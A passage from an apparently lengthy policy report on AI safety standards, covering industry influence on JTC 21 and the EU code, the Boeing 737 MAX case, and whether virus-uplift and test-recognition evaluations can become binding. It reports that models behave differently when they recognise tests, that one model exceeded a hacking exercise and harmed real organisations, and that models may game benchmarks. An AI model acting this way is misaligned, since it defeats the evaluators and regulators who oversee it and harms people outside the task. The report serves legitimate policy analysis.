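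A more basic objection is that standards mostly spread good practice from the best companies to the rest. Nobody yet has a reliable method for detecting deception in a capable model, so there may be little good practice to spread, and alignment researchers would do more good by working on the problem itself. This is a serious argument against writing a detailed deception test into a standard today. It is a weaker argument for staying off the committees, because they will write testing standards anyway, and someone has to stop them from treating a weak test as proof of safety.

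Both kinds of expert are necessary, but probably not in equal numbers. Most clauses in a safety standard are about records, responsibilities and procedures, and people like Gealy are well qualified to write them. Alignment researchers matter most when a committee sets its scope and when it decides what a test result proves. One or two might be enough if the others listened to them. The EU code's safety chapter covers loss of control and deception, although only two of its nine leaders came close to being alignment researchers. But those nine didn't need to reach a consensus, as JTC 21 does, so two alignment researchers there would probably achieve less.

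### Paid placements and expert surveys

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety in late 2025. One of its six recommendations for training programmes is "direct policy embedding", which means placing researchers where policy is made. A standards body could be a host. A funder might pay an alignment researcher's salary, fees and travel for two years while she works with AFNOR or BSI. This would remove the financial barrier and give her time to learn the process, although she still couldn't discuss the drafts in public. The choice of funder would matter, because if OpenAI lent JTC 21 one of its own researchers, the committee would gain expertise but also another member with a stake in the outcome.

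Government AI safety institutes could send staff who already have a salary. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares groups of countries that could write standards for advanced AI with the institutes' help. It rates a small group of like-minded governments highly on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and suggests that such a group could work on safety thresholds. SC 42 represents many more countries, and the institutes could take part there too. Britain's institute had about 50 people working on technical safety in 2025, by the forum post's estimate, so it could spare someone more easily than Apollo Research could.

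Another idea is to survey safety experts regularly about which practices are mature enough to standardise and which should come first. Each expert would need only about an hour, and a committee could see whether most of them trusted a particular deception test before making it compulsory. The second draft of the EU's code relied on the majority view of safety researchers to define "state of the art", and a survey like this would have made that definition easier to apply. The organisers would have to decide whom to ask, and the answers could change a good deal depending on whether they used Olson's idea of a safety job or the forum post's. They should also publish the results from developers' employees separately, since those employees would be judging tests their own companies might have to pass.

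## Does the weight of industry weaken the requirements?

Company employees and consultants make up much of JTC 21, and AI developers had private workshops with the experts who wrote the EU's code of practice. That doesn't prove industry weakened either text. A Microsoft engineer could attend every meeting and lose most of the arguments, or propose the strictest clause in the standard.

### What would count as evidence

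*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, describes *regulatory capture* as industries coming to dominate the bodies meant to oversee them. According to the paper, the risk is higher where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Advanced AI fits these conditions very well, which is a good reason to look for capture but doesn't show that it has happened.

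To show that a company influenced a particular requirement, a researcher needs an earlier version of the text, the company's request to change it, and a later version that demands less. Yackee and Yackee used similar evidence to study ordinary American regulations in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They compared draft and final rules from 1994 to 2001 with almost 1,700 public comments, and found that businesses influenced the final rules but other commenters didn't. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a paper on public comments to AI regulators, cites their study.

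A few changes to AI rules pass this test or come close:

- The second draft of the EU's code let providers submit their Model Report on the day of release instead of beforehand, because providers were worried about the earlier deadline.
- California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 to address the concerns of opponents, who included technology trade groups.
- The Trump administration cut the period of early access to new models from 90 days to a maximum of 30 after companies complained.

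None of these texts came from a formal standards committee. JTC 21's early drafts and minutes are confidential, so outsiders can't run the same comparison there.

The test also can't show whether industry's influence did harm, only that it existed. If a draft required a safety test that nobody knew how to run, a company would be right to ask the drafters to remove that requirement.

### Testimony from inside JTC 21

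Most of what outsiders know about influence on the committee comes from two sets of interviews. Corporate Europe Observatory spoke to more than ten people active in European AI standards. Many asked not to be named, understandably given the confidentiality rules, so readers can't judge their motives or tell whether two quotes came from the same person.

The other set is academic. Mélanie Gornet's doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), reports on interviews with 16 JTC 21 experts between April and October 2024. Gornet joined AFNOR and attended committee meetings. She and Hélène Herman, a doctoral student in sociology, conducted most of the interviews together. They chose people from large technology companies, small firms, universities, consumer groups and public authorities.

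All 16 interviewees mentioned industry's strong presence, but they disagreed about whether it was a problem. Ten had joined through AFNOR, so the sample may mostly reflect French experience. Gornet kept people and companies anonymous, and suspected that interviewees were using her to promote their own positions. An earlier version of the study, *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024), describes the committee as "a highly diplomatic arena".

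The table grades the evidence for six ways in which companies might influence a text, including the code of practice.

| Mechanism | Evidence that companies use it | Evidence that it lowered a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Placing staff in several national delegations | Strong | None for a specific clause |
| Hiring consultants who don't name their clients | Moderate | None |
| Supplying the first version of a text | Strong | Weak; the best-known attempt failed |
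| Outlasting other participants | Moderate | Weak; delay helped postpone the law, but nobody has shown intent |
| Holding information that others lack | Strong | Weak |
| Threatening not to sign a voluntary code | Strong for Meta | Moderate |

### Seven objections from one company

One of Gornet's interviewees described presenting a proposal and seeing seven people from different countries object within ten seconds. All seven worked for the same company and reported to the same team leader. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory a very similar story, also with seven countries and a shared manager. The expert may well be Gornet's interviewee, so it is safest to treat the two accounts as one.

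Other interviewees told Gornet that they had seen similar behaviour. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, also said on the record that she had seen experts defend comments by company colleagues in other countries' delegations. That is weaker evidence of coordination, since two engineers at one company may simply agree.

The tactic could work well under JTC 21's rules. A proposal needs consensus, and seven objections from seven countries look like broad opposition if nobody knows who employs the objectors. Gornet reports that most working groups now ask experts to display their employer, though plenary meetings require only a name and country. Neither account identifies the proposal the seven people opposed, so it could have been a strict test or a badly written definition.

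Companies also lead some delegations. In January 2025, Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three of them, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. This gives Microsoft less power than it might seem to, because a head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed on. One expert said the real influence was in how someone presents the position, for example by abstaining "in a way that gets everyone else to object".

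### Consultants with unnamed clients

Four of Gornet's interviewees mentioned companies that hire consultants to represent them. One, who works for a large technology company, complained that nobody knows whom these consultants work for and said Chinese companies use them more than American ones do. The complaint is partly about competitors, so it isn't neutral.

No one has publicly linked a consultant on JTC 21 to both a client and a change in the text. This could mean that undisclosed clients rarely influence the text through consultants, or that they do so without being noticed, as intended. If consultants had to declare their clients to the committee, other members could at least find out which explanation is right.

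### Writing the first version

Working groups often start without a draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies offer their internal policies as a starting point and that this lets them "set the frame". A company has less to change if the final standard stays close to its own policy.

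Small firms can do this too. The head of one told Gornet that they wanted a standard to use their own definition of a technical concept so they could tell customers that their product did exactly what the standard described.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, is the best-documented case. A Microsoft employee edited it at SC 42 and was also the editor for quality management at JTC 21. According to an expert active on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it. Adoption would have suited them, because under the standard a company sets its own performance requirements and an auditor checks whether it met them.

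But the companies didn't succeed. JTC 21 agreed to go through the international standard line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission later found the standard unsuitable too. The dispute delayed work on the European replacement by more than a year. Some of the original wording may have survived in EN 18286, but nobody has published a comparison.

### Staying longer than everyone else

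An expert who wants to block a clause can keep objecting to its wording. One of Gornet's interviewees said that someone can spend three hours on a paragraph, come back to it at the next meeting, and eventually drive the other experts away. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) described a related problem in American rulemaking, where companies can submit so much technical material that other groups lack the resources to keep up.

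In the October 2025 shortcut, CEN-CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group of "already-active experts" to work on the six most delayed drafts. The people who had been active longest were probably the most likely to be chosen, and some of them may have been civil society experts.

JTC 21 worked slowly, but there are many possible explanations besides deliberate delay by industry. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that AI systems behave partly at random and depend on their data, and that methods for evaluating them are immature. Gornet's interviewees also blamed a shortage of experts and the experts' inexperience with harmonised standards. One interviewee thought that civil society members slowed the work because some knew less about the technology.

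Legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing, so the delay did reduce companies' duties for a while. But there is no public evidence that any company planned this, and late standards also create uncertainty for companies that want to comply.

### Knowing what others don't

There is a strong argument for having developers on a committee, because specifying a test requires knowing how testing works in practice, and AI companies often know this best. A university researcher might design an excellent deception test without realising that it would take three months to run on a commercial model. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that private companies are the main users of the results.

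The same knowledge makes companies' objections hard to check. An academic on JTC 21 told Gornet that industry experts keep metrics out of standards by saying the field isn't mature enough. That is true for many AI tests, but a committee without its own specialists can't easily tell when it is just an excuse.

Waiting for better evidence doesn't necessarily solve this. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that AI companies influence the evidence too, because they do much of the research and have close ties to universities. It compares them to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which delayed regulation by disputing the science. The comparison is only partly fair, since several AI companies publish research on how their own models deceive people. But they choose what to publish, and if they don't publish a test, a committee may not know to require it.

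Companies can stay on the committee, but outsiders need comparable access. The European Commission (2025) says that experts in fundamental rights are much more involved in AI standards than in standards for other product safety laws. Their expertise could help the committee judge a claim about bias testing, though probably not one about whether a model has recognised that it is being tested.

### Refusing to sign

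This threat applies only to voluntary documents, and Meta carried it out. The threat's effect is less clear. The EU's code made discrimination an optional risk, as Google and Microsoft had asked, but the reason may have been legal.

The companies also had a reason to sign, since those that refused would have faced more questions from the AI Office. Google and Microsoft signed even though the final code required outside testing, which industry had opposed. The drafters therefore had more bargaining power than the Commission's need for signatures suggested, at least with companies other than Meta.

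### Influence that leaves no trace

Comparing drafts can't show that a requirement is missing if nobody proposed it. For example, Singapore's proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 never mentioned misalignment, so no company had to ask for that topic to be removed.

Research on capture suggests that this earlier stage matters. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how industry exerts influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss. Thirteen, only two fewer, mentioned lobbying and other advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine control of information. These are experts' impressions, not measured effects.

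*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 for assumptions that speakers shared, including industry's ideas of the public interest. If everyone in a hearing assumes that only developers can understand their models, for example, the senators may never discuss independent testing. Such an analysis can identify the assumption, but it can't show that a company caused it or that the law would otherwise have been stricter.

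### Companies that want different things

Members from industry often disagree. Large companies can afford to design their own way of complying with the AI Act, while small ones often want a standard that specifies exactly what to do. One small-business expert told Gornet, "There is industry and industry." Chinese companies sometimes work with academics to block American companies' proposals.

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI applications and have to use the standards, paying particular attention to start-ups and small firms. The organisations included Mistral, which makes language models, and the defence company Helsing. *European AI Standards* calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone" of efficient compliance with the AI Act. European industry as a whole is therefore unlikely to want the standards to fail, although companies may want a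 standard without wanting a strict one. Interviews like these can show what companies need from a standard, but not who changed a clause.

Many industry members also have little to do with advanced AI. In CEN-CENELEC's interview *Meet young professionals in European Standardization* (2025), Tiphanie Bent of the financial company SIX Group says she is "actively defending the interests of this industry", meaning finance, in several groups, including SC 42. A bank that buys AI models may want its suppliers to test them thoroughly.

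Vague requirements aren't proof of corporate influence either. One of Gornet's interviewees complained that an ISO standard defines "performance" as a "measurable result", which is useless to an auditor. Companies may like such wording, but Gornet found that some civil society experts also wanted standards to avoid thresholds, because they thought only democratic lawmakers should decide how much harm to people's rights is acceptable. Hallensleben (2025), in *Generative AI and international standardization*, writes that consensus has "limitations in practice". A sentence that many people have to agree on may end up vague even if none of them wanted it to be.

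### What happened at Boeing

Aviation shows what investigators can find when they have access to the records. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for aircraft but lets some manufacturers' employees check compliance on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and a few dozen FAA officials supervised them.

The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. On two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, faulty data from a single sensor on the plane triggered the software. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

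The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

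One episode meets the test for influence almost perfectly. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how the software worked. The FAA had then deleted references to the software from its report on what pilots needed to learn, and U.S. airlines' manuals left it out too. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud, and prosecutors never charged the other.

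Even so, few people concluded that manufacturers should have no role. A special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary supported keeping the system, since the FAA would have needed an enormous staff to replace it. Congress also kept the system, but in December 2020 it gave the FAA more control over which of the manufacturers' employees could act for the agency, banned managers from interfering with them, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

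The comparison with AI isn't exact. Boeing's employees mainly checked an aircraft against rules the FAA had written, whereas AI companies also help write the rules. The FAA could also draw on decades of accident data, and investigators could trace each crash to a particular fault. They established what Boeing had asked for because they could demand internal messages and question witnesses. The European Ombudsman inspected documents about the AI standards, but she was investigating the Commission, not the companies whose employees sit on JTC 21.

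## What decides whether an evaluation becomes binding?

A test can drop out of the rules even if no company lobbies against it. Whether a test becomes binding depends on at least eight decisions: what the rule-writers may cover, the legal form of their document, whether the test appears in normative or informative text, which verb introduces it, who sets the pass level, who runs the test, whether an official body recognises the document, and what happens to a company that skips the test.

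The virus test, for example, measures how much a model helps novices plan the production of a dangerous virus. The recognition test checks whether a model behaves differently when it identifies a situation as a test. Testers might run the office scenario in two versions, one that looks artificial and one as close as possible to real work. If the model tampers with records in 1 of 100 artificial runs and 6 of 100 realistic ones, ordinary tests make it look safer than it is.

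### Getting into the text

The rule-writers first need a mandate that covers the test's subject. Both tests fall outside JTC 21's mandate, because the Commission has asked it only for standards on high-risk systems. At other bodies, the recognition test is more likely than the other to fall outside the mandate. NIST's AI 800-1, for example, covers only misuse.

Whether a test is binding also depends on the legal form of the document that contains it. Both tests fit within the EU's code of practice, but the code is voluntary and Meta refused to sign it. In California, SB 53 binds a company to its published framework, so a test has legal force only if the company includes it there. Anthropic has a safety policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework", which it wrote for SB 53. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has complained that the compliance framework contains no binding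 provisions on models used inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, California might be unable to enforce a promise in Anthropic's safety policy to run the recognition test before its staff use a new model.

A test that is included in the document can still end up in an informative (non-binding) annex, as the examples of hazards did in JTC 21's draft on risk management. The recognition test is the more likely of the two to end up there, because an annex is a convenient compromise when a committee can't agree on whether a method works.

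The choice of verb can also make one of the two tests more binding than the other. Under the EU's code, providers must set capability tiers for biological risk, but those tiers only "may" take account of propensities, which the recognition test measures. A provider could also try to avoid the virus test by relying on a written exam about laboratory work, because the code requires state-of-the-art evaluation of biological risk but doesn't specifically require a trial with novices.

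### Making the text count

A compulsory test achieves little if the company can choose a pass level that its model is sure to meet. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to two of the company's danger thresholds, one for novel biological and chemical weapons and one for automated AI research. A company can have good reasons to change a threshold, such as the old one measuring the wrong thing, but Anthropic didn't need any official's approval to make these changes.

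Companies also judge whether a model has reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone would have to decide, for the recognition test, how large a gap between tested and real behaviour is acceptable, and no regulator is known to have proposed a figure.

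Who runs a test affects how much anyone can learn from it. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's research abilities before its release and had access to the model for 10 business days, half the example period in the EU's code. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary. Ten days would be too short for most virus trials, which need volunteers. An outsider running the recognition test would also want to know which scenarios the model had seen in training.

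Anthropic has since become more open. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with the biosecurity specialists at SecureBio. These arrangements should make both tests easier to run, though they depend on Anthropic's continued consent.

European standards also need official recognition. The Commission cited EN 18286 but rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to comply with the same article. The Commission's checklist calls for reproducible tests, a requirement that would probably count against the recognition test. It could also count against the virus test if two laboratories recruited different novices and got different results.

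The last decision is the penalty. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and a company might rather pay that than delay an important release for a two-month virus trial. The AI Office can impose much larger fines, but it would first have to show that the company broke a rule. That is harder with the recognition test, because a company can dispute whether the test is part of the state of the art. Even a specific accusation may not lead to a penalty. None is known to have followed the watchdog's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

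### Is the virus test ready?

In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants who could use its Claude Opus 4 model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet, each with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's danger threshold, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

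The research group Active Site tested practical work instead. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices tried a series of laboratory tasks related to producing a virus, some with help from AI models and some with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, which was not a significant difference. However, the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (slightly less success) to 2.62 (more than double).

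The models of mid-2025 would probably have counted as a possible danger under a standard that specified the written test, but would probably have passed under one that specified the laboratory test. Neither test is wrong, but the written test doesn't show whether an attacker could carry out a plan, and eight weeks in a laboratory with beginners doesn't show what a more skilled group could do.

Halving the uncertainty in the laboratory trial would also take roughly four times as many people, or about 600. The results depend on how much time participants have and how well they use the model. By the time a trial ends, the developer may have released a better model. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", so the 2025 laboratory result is weak evidence that today's models are safe.

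### Is the recognition test ready?

Models were already fairly good at spotting tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

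But a model can recognise a test without behaving any differently, and a change in behaviour is harder to measure than recognition. METR (2026) ran into this problem in March when reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but thought the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the results. It also found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR would have been less confident if people hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release wouldn't have that evidence.

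Results also vary from run to run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute gave to Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. If every run had the same 21% chance of this, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had about a 31% chance of never seeing it.

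According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. The newer models could have been trained better, or they could have realised that they were being tested. The recognition test is supposed to settle this question, but two of the best-equipped teams in the field couldn't agree on the answer.

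METR's review of October 2026 is the clearest evidence that misalignment tests aren't mature. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

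This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say the company's feedback didn't change their conclusions. Anthropic's report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The virus test is good enough to make compulsory, as long as companies report the uncertainty and explain which kind of attacker the result covers. The recognition test is good enough for companies to run and report, but not to have a pass mark, because a model that behaves equally well in both versions of the office scenario may be trustworthy or may have recognised both as tests.

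### Why objective rules favour what is easy to measure

A mature product test can be very exact. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, describe the Commission's specification for medical tests that detect HIV and similar infections. The specification sets how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople administer the test, what to record and which thresholds the product must pass. With this detail, a manufacturer knows what to do and an inspector can repeat the work.

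This works partly because an HIV test doesn't behave differently when someone inspects it. Engines and traditional software can also be checked one component at a time, but Pouget and Zuhdi say machine learning systems are more like the human body, whose behaviour doctors can't deduce from a design. They say this is one reason many AI standards focus on governance and transparency and are vague about technical requirements.

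A committee that has to write an objective and reproducible rule anyway will tend to choose whatever it can count. For biological risk, that might be a multiple-choice exam, which any laboratory can repeat in an afternoon, although a trial with novices is more informative. For misalignment, it might be a published set of scenarios with a pass mark, although developers could train their models on it. Ajeya Cotra of METR raises a similar concern about the alignment scores that companies already report, writing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

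Fixed tests also become less informative as models improve. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research that those tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the company's finding therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A standard that required the old tests would have produced reproducible results, but they would have been nearly useless for ruling out that ability. The survey was probably more informative, but the Commission seems very unlikely to cite a standard that relies on the opinions of 16 employees.

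There is still a good case for demanding objectivity. If a cited European standard were vague, almost any company could claim the presumption of conformity. Clear rules also protect companies from officials who might favor some firms over others.

### Require a process

A rule can require competent testing without naming a specific test, so it can stay in force for years while the tests change. It might require qualified testers, full access to the model, a minimum number of runs and a report on how the model behaves when it seems to recognise a test. The EU's code already works somewhat like this, and Roberts and Ziosi similarly advise writing standards mainly about processes.

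But a company can follow every step and still release a dangerous model. An auditor can confirm that it hired qualified people, ran 100 scenarios and wrote a report, without knowing whether the scenarios were any good. Pouget and Zuhdi found this weakness in general risk management standards, which require an organisation to set criteria for acceptable risk but give little meaningful guidance on how to set them. A process rule is therefore most useful for things an auditor can check and that clearly affect the result, such as the number of runs, but someone still has to judge what the result means.

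### Require a written safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, in which 167 people died. The operator has to explain why its platform is safe, and the regulator can reject the explanation.

AI companies have started to write something similar. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), written as practice for possible future obligations under the company's own policy, concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the misalignment section of its August 2026 report, Anthropic divided its argument into eight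 main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A critic can challenge a single claim and ask what happens to the conclusion if that claim fails.

Challenges to these reports have had some effect. METR (2026) said in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that it expected the company to revise the public version. The reports also reveal facts that a pass mark would not. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that contractors had used models without bioweapon filters for eleven months. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

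A safety case can only be as good as the science behind it. Engineers know a great deal about how oil platforms catch fire, but Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She thinks companies' current claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. A regulator that demanded a safety case today might get 70 pages of plausible argument and have no way to tell whether it was right.

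The company also controls most of the evidence. Much of the material Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more important for other experts to see it. Without that access, only a few people chosen by the company can challenge the evaluation.

### Let a regulator order the tests

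A regulator can instead choose the tests itself, shortly before it needs the results, as Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to do. The AI Office could replace a test that has become too easy, or write new office scenarios that the developer has never seen. This approach suits the recognition test particularly well, although a capable model might still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as a test.

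Bank regulation offers a precedent. Each year the US Federal Reserve chooses a new hypothetical economic crisis and estimates whether the largest banks would survive it. This keeps banks from preparing for one fixed scenario, but they have complained for years about the Fed's secrecy. Banking groups sued over that secrecy in December 2024, and the Fed later proposed to publish its models and invite comments on its scenarios.

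AI companies would have a stronger complaint, because the Fed has decades of data on loan losses and nobody has comparable data on deceptive models. A company could spend months preparing a release and then fail a secret test that other experts would consider worthless. A regulator could also be too lenient, through lack of skill or political pressure. The Trump administration told NIST's centre to pause its public reports, and if the tests are secret too, outsiders are unlikely to notice if someone makes them easier.

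A process rule is probably the best basis for the virus test, because a committee can already specify the number of participants, their background and how to report the uncertainty. Regulator-ordered tests look more promising for the recognition test, but for now their results should lead to an investigation of the model rather than an automatic pass or fail. A safety case would help with both, since the company would have to explain what its results prove.

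The EU already combines all three to some extent. The code requires a process and a Model Report that is close to a safety case, and the AI Office can order tests. But only the Office gets the full report, so challenging it falls mainly to the Office's small safety unit and the outside experts it consults.
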